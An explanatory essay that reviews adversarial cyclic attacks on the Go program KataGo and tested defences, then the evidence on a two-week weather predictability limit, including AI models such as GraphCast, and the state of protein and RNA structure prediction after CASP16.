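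The adversary wins with a "cyclic attack." In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late. People can learn to carry out this attack, and beginners can easily be taught to defend against it. The attack also works against several other Go programs.

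By the Elo formula, a 97% score would put the adversary about 600 points above KataGo, which is absurd for a player that loses to amateurs. KataGo also falls far short of Regan's condition for a top-class player, since it scored only 3% against the adversary. KataGo's average strength was far above the human level, but that was not evidence that it could compete with every opponent. The 25% premise for chess engines would also fail if someone trained a successful adversary against them.

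KataGo's developer began adding positions from the cyclic attack to its training in December 2022. At first, only 0.08% of the games KataGo played against itself used these positions, but that was enough for it to learn to beat the original adversary. With further training, the adversary could beat KataGo again. The new attack took more computing power for each gain in win rate, so Wang and colleagues thought that training KataGo on many more such positions might eventually make the computing power needed to exploit it impractical.

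In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for KataGo. The first was KataGo's own training on hand-made positions, which its developer had expanded by then. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo learned to stop them. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board mainly through small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

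| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on hand-made positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, but none stopped the new adversaries. After the nine rounds, KataGo almost always beat the earlier attackers, but a new adversary won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. Training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. Deeper search helped against this adversary, which won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

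Most of the successful attacks were new forms of the cyclic attack, with rings of a different size or different stones inside them. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo often couldn't apply what it had learned about one form to another. One adversary found a different kind of weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing.

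The vision transformer's losses suggest that the type of neural network is not the main cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, in which a program plays only opponents that share its mistakes. If they are right, a different training method could remove the weakness, but more self-play might not.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues tested a later design that alternates the two kinds of network layer, and it resisted the old attack better than a conventional network. Both networks played 720 games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. The original adversary's success rate was 70.44% against the conventional network and 23.91% against the new one. Both networks had learned from a million human games, so the experiment doesn't show whether the design would fix the weakness in KataGo,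 which learns from self-play. Ju and colleagues also didn't train a new adversary against their network, and the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested had all failed only after new adversaries were trained against them.

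## Is there a hard limit on how far ahead the weather can be forecast?

Meteorologists widely accept that there is a limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast, and they usually put it at about two weeks. Beyond this predictability limit, a forecast for a particular day would be no better than the long-run average for the place and season. Unlike the limit on how well anyone can play checkers, this one has not been proved. The evidence for it comes mostly from computer models of the atmosphere, and a recent experiment with an AI model suggests that the limit for large weather patterns may be closer to a month.

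### How far ahead forecasts are useful today

A forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere. A model then moves this state forward in time, step by step. Physics-based models solve the equations of fluid flow and heat on a grid, while AI models use a neural network trained on records of past weather.

Meteorologists often score forecasts by the anomaly correlation, which measures how closely the predicted departures from the seasonal average match the actual ones, usually in the pressure pattern about five kilometres up. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast unrelated to the weather scores 0, and by convention a forecast counts as useful if it scores at least 0.6. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2018) reported in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* that the best forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts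 (ECMWF) were useful for about ten days, compared with seven days 30 years earlier, a gain of about one day per decade. Hurricane forecasts improved at a similar pace. Five-day forecasts of the position of Atlantic storms had a smaller average error in 2016 than two-day forecasts had in 1990.

A forecast stops being useful by this standard well before it reaches the predictability limit. Suppose the forecast departures and the actual ones both have variance σ². The average squared error is then

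σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2σ²(1 − r)

At r = 0.6 the mean squared error is 0.8σ², compared with σ² for always forecasting the seasonal average. Below r = 0.5 the forecast does worse than the seasonal average. But a forecaster can multiply each predicted departure from that average by r, which lowers the error to σ²(1 − r²). This is below σ² whenever r is above zero, so even a forecast with a low positive r contains some information.

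AI models have caught up with physics-based ones in the past few years. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the two now perform comparably at lead times from hours to about a month. AI models can also run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster, according to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026). But they still depend on physics-based models for their training data and usually for the analysis (the estimate of current conditions from which a forecast starts), and they can do worse on record-breaking extremes.

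So far, AI has reduced the computing needed for forecasts more than it has extended how far ahead they reach. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Pangu-Weather, an AI model published in 2023, stayed above 0.6 for 9.3 days. The paper's test differed from ECMWF's, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but both are close to ten days.

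### Errors that double at a fixed rate

Every analysis contains errors, because weather stations, balloons and satellites can't measure the whole atmosphere exactly. The atmosphere is also chaotic, so these errors tend to grow. If an error of size e₀ doubles every d days, its size after t days is

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/d)

Suppose the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches size E. Solving for the time at which this happens gives

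T = d × log₂(E/e₀)

For example, if errors double every 1.5 days and the starting error is 1% of E, the forecast lasts 1.5 × 6.64 = 10 days. Each halving of the starting error adds one doubling, or 1.5 days. A tenfold cut adds five days, so a 30-day forecast would require a starting error 10,000 times smaller.

Heninger and Johnson describe these as logarithmic returns, which make progress difficult but don't create an absolute limit. In the example, cutting the starting error by a factor of a trillion would add about 60 days. They point out that quantum effects prevent perfect measurements, but a limit set only by such tiny errors could be far beyond two weeks. For the limit to be near two weeks, smaller errors must grow faster than larger ones.

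### Lorenz's argument for a finite limit

In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason why weather forecasts might have a hard limit. He considered a fluid with eddies of many sizes. In the atmosphere, these range from storms thousands of kilometres across to small gusts, and the smaller ones change more quickly. An error in a small eddy soon spoils the forecast of that eddy, then spreads to eddies about twice as large, and so on until it reaches the largest ones.

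Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, explain how the total time depends on the energy spectrum, which describes how much of the wind's energy belongs to eddies of each size. Let k be the wavenumber, which is large for small eddies, and let E(k) now stand for the energy spectrum. The only combination of k and E(k) that has the units of time is

τ ∝ 1 / √(k³ E(k))

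This gives an eddy's turnover time τ, up to a constant factor. Over a wide range of smaller sizes, the atmosphere's spectrum is close to E(k) ∝ k^(−5/3). Then k³E(k) is proportional to k^(4/3), and τ to k^(−2/3). Halving an eddy's size doubles k, so it multiplies the turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63.

If the largest eddy takes a time τ₀, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies needs a total time of

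S = τ₀ (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …)

Multiplying both sides by 0.63 gives the same series without its first term. This means 0.63S = S − τ₀, so S = τ₀/(1 − 0.63), or about 2.7τ₀. If the largest eddies took five days to turn over, the limit would be about 13.5 days. The table compares this with a fluid in which eddies of every size take equally long.

| Eddy sizes the error passes through | Total time if all take equally long | Total time if each halving of size cuts the time to 0.63 |
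|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 τ₀ | 1.00 τ₀ |
| 2 | 2.00 τ₀ | 1.63 τ₀ |
| 3 | 3.00 τ₀ | 2.03 τ₀ |
| 5 | 5.00 τ₀ | 2.43 τ₀ |
| 10 | 10.00 τ₀ | 2.68 τ₀ |
| Infinitely many | No limit | 2.70 τ₀ |

In the last column, each halving of the smallest eddies measured adds less forecast time than the one before. After ten sizes, all further improvements would add only about 1% to the forecast range. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) calls this the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos, in which a small enough starting error allows a forecast of any length. Lorenz's calculation covered 21 sizes from 38 metres to 40,000 kilometres. It gave a limit of about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for storm systems, and 16.8 days for the largest scale.

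The argument depends heavily on the spectrum. If E(k) is proportional to k^(−3), then k³E(k) is constant and eddies of every size take equally long, as in the middle column. The real atmosphere is close to k^(−3) at the scale of large storm systems and close to k^(−5/3) at smaller scales (Judt, 2018, *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*). Lorenz emphasised results that used k^(−5/3) for the large systems as well. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* describes this as part of the main objection to his model.

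A mathematical result seems to contradict Lorenz. His model treats the air as a two-dimensional fluid, and mathematicians have proved that the standard equations for such a fluid allow forecasts of any length if the starting error is small enough. Leung and colleagues reconcile the two. With a spectrum shallower than k^(−3), the starting error has to become dramatically smaller as the model includes finer eddies. This stops only at the scale where viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, smooths the eddies out, and nobody can measure the atmosphere that finely. The limit could therefore be absolute in practice even if it isn't in the mathematics. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the limit was a rigorous property of the full three-dimensional equations.

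Shen, Pielke and Zeng (2024), in *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates*, go further and reject the series as evidence for a particular limit. They found no consistent factor of 0.63 in Lorenz's published numbers. They also show that the sum depends on the choice of steps, because the turnover times would add up without limit if the error passed through evenly spaced wavenumbers instead of doublings. Doublings are the more natural choice if eddies mainly affect others of similar size, but that is an assumption about turbulence. Lorenz's argument gives a good reason to expect a finite limit, but not a reliable way to calculate it.

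### Where the figure of two weeks came from

Shen and colleagues trace the two-week limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, though people often credit Lorenz's 1969 paper. Charney's group used an early global model, the Mintz–Arakawa model, in which errors doubled about every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks.

Later models gave very different doubling times. According to Judt, estimates fell as the models became more realistic, and have settled at 1.2 to 1.7 days over the past few decades. At 1.5 days per doubling, an error grows about 650-fold in two weeks. The two-week figure has therefore outlasted the measurement it was based on, and some of the agreement between old and new estimates may be luck. In the 1970s and 1980s, Lorenz himself obtained limits of about three weeks using other versions of the spectrum. Lorenz (1975) also cautioned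 that the theory that predictability is eventually lost does not show how fast this happens.

### Experiments with nearly identical simulations

Researchers now estimate the limit mainly with twin experiments. They run the same model twice from almost the same starting state, treat one run as the real weather and the other as the forecast, and measure how quickly the two diverge. The difference stops growing when the runs are no more alike than two randomly chosen days from the same season. Because both runs use the same model, all of the forecast's error comes from the difference in starting states.

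Zhang and colleagues ran ECMWF's model on a nine-kilometre grid from six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. For each date they made ten 20-day runs, varying the starting conditions by as much as the errors in a real analysis, and ten more varying them by one-tenth as much. The differences between runs stopped growing after 10 to 12 days in the first set and after 14 to 15 days in the second.

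One of the December cases shows how little accuracy the forecast had left by then. The main 15-day forecast missed the unusual cold across much of northern Europe in early January 2016. Another run, which differed from the main one by only a tenth of the usual error, predicted slightly above-normal temperatures in northern Europe and extreme cold in most of the United States, where temperatures were actually normal to slightly warm.

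The gains also shrank as the starting error got smaller. Zhang and colleagues estimate that cutting today's error in half would add two days. With a fixed doubling time, a tenfold cut would then add 6.6 days, but they found a gain of only three to five. They fitted the growth of the error with the formula

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

where ε is the error as a share of its maximum, α is the growth rate in large weather systems, and β represents errors spreading up from small scales such as thunderstorms. If β is zero, this is the logistic curve, and a smaller starting error always buys more time. If β is above zero, the error grows even from a perfect start. According to their fit, reducing the starting error almost to zero would extend the forecast by only hours or even minutes beyond what the tenfold cut achieves.

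Judt used a four-kilometre grid, fine enough to simulate large thunderstorms directly. He also used a much smaller starting difference, adding random temperature changes of about 0.01°C to one run of each pair. The differences first grew in thunderstorms and along weather fronts, where they initially doubled in less than an hour. By the fifth day they had spread through the whole lower atmosphere and took more than a day and a half to double. This is the pattern expected from Lorenz's argument. Halving the initial random changes would have extended the forecast by less than an hour.

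The differences between the two runs in Judt's longest pair stopped growing on day 17. His other two pairs ended too early to show a limit, so he prefers the vaguer estimate of two to three weeks. In the stratosphere, above most of the weather, the differences were still growing after 20 days.

Selz (2019), in *Estimating the Intrinsic Limit of Predictability Using a Stochastic Convection Scheme*, used less computation by adding random variations to a global model to represent the effects of thunderstorms, instead of simulating them in detail. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, summarise the results of Judt and Selz as a limit of about 17 days in the midlatitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

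| Experiment | Difference at the start | When differences stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, realistic errors | As large as errors in a real analysis | 10–12 days |
| Zhang and colleagues, reduced errors | One-tenth as large | 14–15 days |
| Judt | Random temperature changes of about 0.01°C | 17 days, from one pair |
| Selz | Random effects of thunderstorms | About 17 days in the midlatitudes |

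The limit differs greatly between kinds of weather. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, features smaller than 200 kilometres became unpredictable in less than three days, and features smaller than 1,000 kilometres in less than ten. A forecaster may know a week ahead that a storm system is coming without knowing which towns will get thunderstorms. The limit also varies from day to day. *The real butterfly effect* (2014) describes rapid error growth from small scales as intermittent. Forecasters can often tell in advance when errors will grow rapidly by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, and checking how quickly the forecasts diverge.

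Ensembles can also remain informative for longer than a single forecast, because averaging removes unpredictable details. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2015 estimate of about 23 days for ensembles. This is consistent with a two-week limit on single forecasts, because the longer figure refers to probabilities and broad patterns rather than the weather at a particular moment.

These experiments suggest that useful forecasts could reach further ahead. If they now reach about ten days, reducing the starting errors tenfold might add up to five days. At the past rate of one day per decade, gaining five days would take about 50 years. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined forecasts of two winter storms and found that the largest starting errors were in the large-scale patterns. This suggests that large-scale errors often limit today's storm forecasts, so measuring small eddies better may not be the best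 way to extend the range of forecasts.

### Starting states tuned with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit by searching for better starting states. They used GraphCast, an AI model that had learned from a reconstruction of the world's weather between 1979 and 2015. This reconstruction, called ERA5, combines past observations with a physics-based model. For each forecast, they started GraphCast from ERA5's estimate of the atmosphere, compared the result with what happened over the following days, and calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error. If x is the starting state, L the forecast error and η the size of each adjustment, each step was

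new x = x − η × ∂L/∂x

They repeated this many times, first for a two-day forecast and then for gradually longer ones. The procedure requires knowing the weather being forecast, so it only works for past weather.

They tuned 732 forecasts, two for every day of 2020, using the first 14 days of weather after each start. At ten days, the average squared error was 86% lower than in the untuned forecasts, and the smallest improvement was 77%. For 61 starting dates, they extended the tuning to 32 days. These forecasts stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days and were still significantly better than the untuned ones at 33 days.

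The most serious objection is that tuning the starting state can compensate for the model's errors as well as correct errors in the analysis. Suppose a model always moves storms eastward too slowly. Starting each storm slightly too far east would improve the forecast, even though the starting state would be less accurate. A low forecast error therefore doesn't prove that the tuned state is closer to the real atmosphere.

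Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving GraphCast's tuned states to Pangu-Weather, which has a different design. If the tuning had only corrected errors in the analysis, both models should have gained about equally. Pangu-Weather gained most at four days, when its error fell by 21% on average, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse. Their earlier case study of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave had found similar gains in both models, but the larger sample did not show this.

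The 21% gain suggests that some of the corrections were real. It may understate their benefit, because Pangu-Weather could use only one of the two starting moments that GraphCast takes, had no input for vertical air motion, and needed the data converted to a finer grid. On average, the corrections strengthened the circulation of air that rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, which other studies suggest ERA5 underestimates. However, two AI models that learned from the same data may share some errors, so a gain in both doesn't completely rule out that the corrections offset errors in the models themselves.

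Vonich and Hakim call their result an existence proof. It shows that GraphCast, given certain starting states, can follow the large-scale weather of 2020 for about four weeks. It does not show that anyone could have predicted that weather, as a toy model illustrates. The model starts with a number between 0 and 1, written in binary, and removes the first digit after the point at every step. It forecasts heads if that digit is 1 and tails if it is 0. For any record of 30 coin tosses, there is a starting number that forecasts every toss correctly, because its digits can be chosen to match the record. But nobody could have found that number before the tosses, and it doesn't help predict the thirty-first.

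GraphCast is much more constrained than this toy model. For the 32-day forecasts, the tuning could adjust only about 1.6% as many values as it had to match, and the changes were about as large as ordinary errors in an analysis. But successive weather maps are similar, so the number of values to match overstates how much independent information the model had to reproduce. Useful skill also ended at 27.5 days, within the 32 days of weather used for tuning. Forecasts tuned on only 14 days stayed more accurate than the untuned ones until about day 30, but a forecast that is still accurate on day 14 has much the same advantage from then on as a new forecast started that day.

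Even if the tuned states are partly right, a forecaster would need an extremely precise starting state. When Vonich and Hakim made small random changes to GraphCast's starting state, the differences in the forecast shrank at first, then doubled about every day. Thirty doublings multiply a difference by about a billion. They also had to use more precise arithmetic to tune beyond 14 days, because the adjustments became too fine for 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven digits.

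Reusing old corrections would not solve the problem, because most of each correction is specific to the weather at the time. The similarity between successive corrections to temperature, wind and pressure patterns faded within a day or two. Vonich and Hakim also applied an average correction to every starting state, which reduced the error by only 1% to 2%. A forecaster can therefore use their result to look for systematic faults in the analysis, but not to issue a 30-day forecast.

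### Why AI weather models lack the butterfly effect

Another reason to doubt that GraphCast can reveal the atmosphere's limit is that other AI models have failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. Palmer describes a 2023 experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig reduced the starting differences between pairs of forecasts to one-thousandth of their usual size. The differences then grew very quickly in a physics-based model, as expected from Lorenz's argument, but not in Pangu-Weather. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* reports a similar problem in four newer AI models that produce ensembles. Errors spread to larger scales in these models, but very small errors did not show the rapid early growth.

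Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to the training data, which leave out small eddies and record the weather only at intervals. They tested the explanation on a simplified set of equations, also devised by Lorenz, in which eight slow variables represent large weather patterns and 256 fast ones represent small-scale processes. They trained 12 neural networks of the same design on different amounts of data from these equations. A network trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but had no butterfly effect. Training on the full data produced rapid error growth much like the true system's, but made forecasts of the slow variables about seven times worse.

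Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that more complete data can produce worse forecasts because a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small eddies on large ones without tracking the small eddies, whose errors grow fastest. In their simplified system, errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly in the coarse network than in the true equations.

They found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four networks that advance the forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. Forecasts made only with the 24-hour network were useful for 9.3 days. With the 1-hour network, small differences grew much faster, and forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

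The butterfly effect may not be the only cause of this drop. The 1-hour network needs 48 steps to reach two days, while the 24-hour network needs two, and each step adds error. The number of steps is probably not a complete explanation, because in the simplified system shorter steps alone did not produce the effect when the fast variables were missing. But the 1-hour network also produced small-scale variations that hardly exist in ERA5, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim to have recreated the real butterfly effect in Pangu-Weather.

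The supposed limit on forecasting the weather from past records was a method plateau. Lorenz doubted in 1969 that this approach could work well, and a later estimate put the amount of data required at about 10³⁰ years. AI models now do it with about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today and see what happened next. Neural networks instead learn general rules for how weather changes, and they can apply what they learn in one region to another.

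### A limit in a model and a limit in the atmosphere

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) expresses the standard view that chaos limits how far ahead any model can forecast, whatever its design or training. Once the uncertainty in a forecast grows as large as the normal variation in the weather, no method can recover the details. Researchers disagree about when this happens, and every estimate depends on a model.

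A model that leaves out processes that make errors grow will overestimate how far ahead the weather can be forecast. The Mintz–Arakawa model's five-day error-doubling time was probably too long for this reason, and AI models may have a similar fault at small scales. Zhang and colleagues think their own estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because finer models will probably include more processes that amplify small errors.

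A model can also underestimate how far ahead the weather can be forecast. Zhang and colleagues mention Lorenz's 1982 suggestion that including more atmospheric processes could increase predictability. The ocean changes slowly and can make some weather patterns easier to forecast, but Judt's model did not simulate its interaction with the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small eddies may have only a weak effect on large weather patterns. If so, AI models would lose little by leaving them out, and the rapid early growth of errors in Judt's experiment would matter less for the largest scales than Lorenz's argument implies.

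The twin experiments are still the better evidence, because physics-based models with different designs and grids gave similar limits and include the rapid growth of small errors that GraphCast lacks. The experiments support a limit of roughly two to three weeks for single forecasts of midlatitude weather, although they can't rule out a longer one for the largest patterns. Starting a detailed physics-based model from Vonich and Hakim's tuned states would be a more direct test. If its forecasts followed the real weather for 30 days despite the butterfly effect, the two-week limit would be hard to defend. If they didn't, the cause could be the butterfly effect or corrections that suit only GraphCast.

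## Is protein structure prediction finished?

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Structure prediction means working out that shape from the order of the amino acids. For single proteins, the best predictions now agree so closely with laboratory measurements that errors in the measurements may explain much of the remaining difference. Predictions of how proteins bind to one another, how they move and how RNA folds are much less accurate.

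### The CASP contest and its main score

Since 1994, researchers have tested their prediction methods every two years in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Laboratories that are about to publish a protein's structure give the organisers its sequence but keep the structure secret, so no system can have seen it in training. Participants submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measured structures. The 2024 contest, CASP16, drew more than 128,000 submissions from 110 research groups, according to the organisers' overview, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025).

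The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and finds the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart. The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Suppose a prediction places 70% of a protein's amino acids within 1 Å of their measured positions, 85% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å. Its score is (70 + 85 + 95 + 100)/4 = 87.5. The top group in CASP16 averaged about the same, 87.6 over 84 domains (compact parts of proteins), and scored above 80 on 69 of them, according to CASP's *groups analysis*.

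GDT_TS has a test ceiling because it ignores improvements below 1 Å. A prediction that puts every amino acid 0.9 Å out of place scores 100, and so does one that puts every amino acid 0.2 Å out of place. A stricter version, GDT_HA, uses cutoffs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. On GDT_HA, the first prediction would score 75 and the second would score 100.

The score also penalizes large proteins more heavily. Suppose a protein has two halves joined by a hinge, and a prediction gets both halves right but the angle between them wrong by 5 degrees. If one half is lined up exactly, an amino acid in the other half will be 0.9 Å out of place if it is 10 Å from the hinge, and 4.4 Å out of place if it is 50 Å away. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the main reason larger structures tended to score lower. The best prediction scored below 90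 in 21 cases, and only three of those came from targets with fewer than 500 amino acids.

### AlphaFold2 and the flat scores that followed

In the early contests, assessors mainly asked whether the methods were useful at all. According to CASP, participants correctly predicted the fold (the overall arrangement of the chain) of most proteins for the first time in 2018. Two years later, AlphaFold2, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, raised the median GDT_TS of the best predictions above 90, and many of its structures were about as accurate as experimental ones.

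AlphaFold2 first searches databases for related proteins from other species and lines up their sequences. Amino acids that touch each other in the folded protein tend to evolve together. For example, if a mutation replaces one with a bulkier amino acid, a smaller one at the position it touches can restore the fit. A neural network trained on known structures uses these patterns to work out which parts of the chain are close together and where the atoms go. It also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is.

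Scores have hardly risen since. The best predictions improved slightly in 2022 and almost not at all in 2024, although DeepMind had released AlphaFold3 by then. Yuan and colleagues found that at least one group in CASP16 predicted the right fold for every target, including those that most groups found difficult. The share of targets with a prediction within 1 Å of the experimental structure did not rise across the three contests from 2020 to 2024. Kryshtafovych and colleagues conclude that, for most proteins, predictions probably match experimental structures as closely as experimental error allows.

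Other findings from CASP16 fit this explanation. Poor predictions became rarer while the best ones stayed about equally good, as one would expect if the best could not improve further. Yuan and colleagues found that predictions agreed better with experimental structures that had higher resolution and fewer violations of basic chemistry, though part of this pattern could arise because larger and more complicated proteins are often harder both to measure and to predict. More direct evidence came from three targets for which an assessor compared the predictions with the laboratories' raw data and could suggest improvements to the experimental structures.

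The flat share of predictions within 1 Å is weaker evidence than it seems. The 1 Å refers to the root-mean-square deviation, which squares the error at each position, averages the squares and takes the square root. Suppose a prediction places 95 of 100 amino acids within 0.5 Å, but a loose tail of five is 10 Å away. The deviation is

√((95 × 0.5² + 5 × 10²) / 100) = 2.3 Å

This prediction misses the 1 Å threshold by a wide margin, although its GDT_TS is at least 95. If the tail moves in the real protein, a better method might never bring the prediction under the threshold. The share of predictions under the threshold would also stay the same if another prediction improved from 0.9 Å to 0.4 Å.

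A plateau in the methods could produce the same flat curve. Most groups in CASP16, especially the successful ones, built on some version of AlphaFold, so any weakness in AlphaFold could limit nearly all of them at once. Kryshtafovych and colleagues infer the experimental limit from the scores and their distribution, not from repeated measurements of the same proteins.

Any single method also has more room to improve than the best scores suggest, because those scores take the best prediction for each target from all the groups. Yuan and colleagues found that each group came close to the best prediction in only about 20% of cases. Groups were also often poor at picking the best of their own predictions. A biologist who needs the structure of one protein has to choose a prediction without knowing which is most accurate, so better selection would still help.

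### How accurate are the experiments?

Nearly all the structures in CASP16 came from two techniques. In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal from many copies of a protein and work out where the atoms are from how the crystal scatters X-rays. In cryo-electron microscopy, they freeze many copies in a thin layer of ice and combine images of them. Both techniques average over many molecules whose shapes are not exactly the same, and researchers then fit a model of the atoms to the averaged data.

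Two good crystal structures of the same protein often differ by around half an ångström along the backbone, and the difference can be much larger in loops and at the loose ends of the chain. Some of the difference is error, such as a wrongly fitted side chain, but some is real, because neighbouring molecules press on a protein in one crystal and not in another, and because the temperature, acidity and binding partners may differ. A prediction made from the sequence alone can't match both structures exactly, since the sequence doesn't include those conditions.

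Proteins also move. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a third technique, can measure proteins in solution, and NMR structures tend to show more flexibility. In recent contests, predictions have almost always matched NMR structures less well than other structures, for reasons that researchers don't fully understand. CASP16's only NMR target among the single proteins was part of a turkey virus protein. The experiment showed a flexible loop where many predictions had a regular helix. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the protein may also take the helix shape, but nobody has tested this yet.

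The same problem came up with a piece of RNA from HIV, which experimenters had observed in two shapes. The closest prediction was a shape between the two. It could be wrong, or it could be a shape the molecule passes through as it changes from one to the other. Comparing it with one or two measured structures can't settle this, so the contest's single "right answer" is a simplification that matters more as predictions get better.

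### What predictors still get wrong

Many proteins work in complexes of several chains bound together. AlphaFold-based methods greatly improved predictions of complexes in 2022, but *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that more than 30% of the 2024 targets were still highly challenging. Each participating group got only about a quarter of those right.

Assessors score a complex partly by its contacts, the pairs of amino acids that touch across the boundary between two chains. If a real complex has 50 contacts, a prediction with 50 contacts, 40 of them correct, scores 0.8. The best predictions in CASP16 averaged about 0.8. That was a little higher than in 2022, but the targets may have been slightly easier. Kryshtafovych and colleagues had no measurement of the noise ceiling for complexes, though they think it is probably higher than 0.8.

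In earlier contests, the organisers told participants how many copies of each chain a complex contains, which a biologist may not know. In CASP16 they withheld this information at first. Many groups still worked it out for about 70% of the targets, usually from related complexes.

Predicting how antibodies bind is especially difficult. An antibody and the molecule it binds have not evolved together across many species, so AlphaFold can't use matching changes in the two to predict where they touch. In CASP16, one group nevertheless succeeded on over 60% of the antibody targets. It used an older physics-based method to generate many ways of fitting the molecules together, then refined them with versions of AlphaFold. There were only eight such targets, and scores were poor on three of them. Still, the group's approach did much better than the usual one, so the other groups' failures looked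 more like a method plateau than a task ceiling.

AlphaFold2 also often fails to respond to changes in the sequence. A single mutation can stop a protein from folding properly, but the predicted structure may barely change. Shortening a protein causes similar trouble. One CASP16 target was a piece of a bird virus protein. In the experimental structure, one segment folded back and joined a sheet, though in the full protein it would probably form part of a separate domain. Most groups predicted a long helix instead. Four of one group's five predictions resembled the experimental structure, so the sequence probably contained enough information to predict it.

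Prediction is also weak for irregular regions, which form neither helices nor sheets, and for loops that change shape on binding. In one bacterial defence protein, most groups predicted the regular parts correctly but got the direction of a loop wrong, because its position depends on a partner protein. Predicting that chain alone is therefore the wrong task, and even a perfect method might need to model the whole complex to place the loop.

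Results were worse when a molecule has several distinct shapes. The assessors counted five of the ten such CASP16 targets as partial successes, and only one prediction of a previously unseen shape was highly accurate. In another test, participants had to predict the full range of positions of a short, flexible link between two parts of a bacterial protein. They could submit up to 1,000 shapes and say how common each one was. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of experimental data.

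Structure prediction is further behind for RNA, a molecule related to DNA that also folds into complicated shapes. CASP16 had 42 RNA targets, and almost all predictions were poor unless a similar structure was already known. Predictors usually got the standard pairs of RNA's building blocks right but missed the unusual pairs that help hold the overall shape together. For one target, the closest prediction contained none of the six unusual pairs seen in the experiment and added one that wasn't there. In the talk *RNA Puzzles*, Miao (2026) listed overall shape, unusual pairs and physical realism as problems that recent programs still have.

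A shortage of training data may be the main reason predictions are less accurate for other molecules and complexes than for single proteins. Single proteins have more known structures than any other kind of molecule or complex, and the public archive of molecular structures released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. The OpenBind project aims to measure 500,000 complexes of proteins with small molecules within five years. If training on these data greatly improves predictions, their present level was not a task ceiling.

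Most drugs are small molecules that bind to proteins. AlphaFold3 placed small molecules with a median error of just over 1 Å on the CASP16 targets, better than any participating group. But a few large failures raised its average error to nearly 2 Å, and many of the test molecules shared fragments with known structures. Drug developers also need to know how strongly each molecule binds. The best ranking of binding strengths put about 71% of pairs in the right order (Kendall's τ of 0.42), compared with 50% for guessing. Participants did no better after receiving the experimental structures, so inaccurate structures were not the main obstacle.

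### CASP17 and the newer models

For CASP17 in 2026, the organisers largely set aside proteins that existing methods predict well. CASP (2026) says the 2024 results suggest a performance plateau, and that the new contest aims to produce breakthroughs where deep learning has not yet succeeded. Its categories include antibodies and other immune complexes, RNA and DNA, molecules that take several shapes, and difficult proteins. The rule of thumb for laboratories offering targets was that a protein AlphaFold3 can model well was probably too easy. An early count by CASP lists 35 RNA targets and 31 protein targets.

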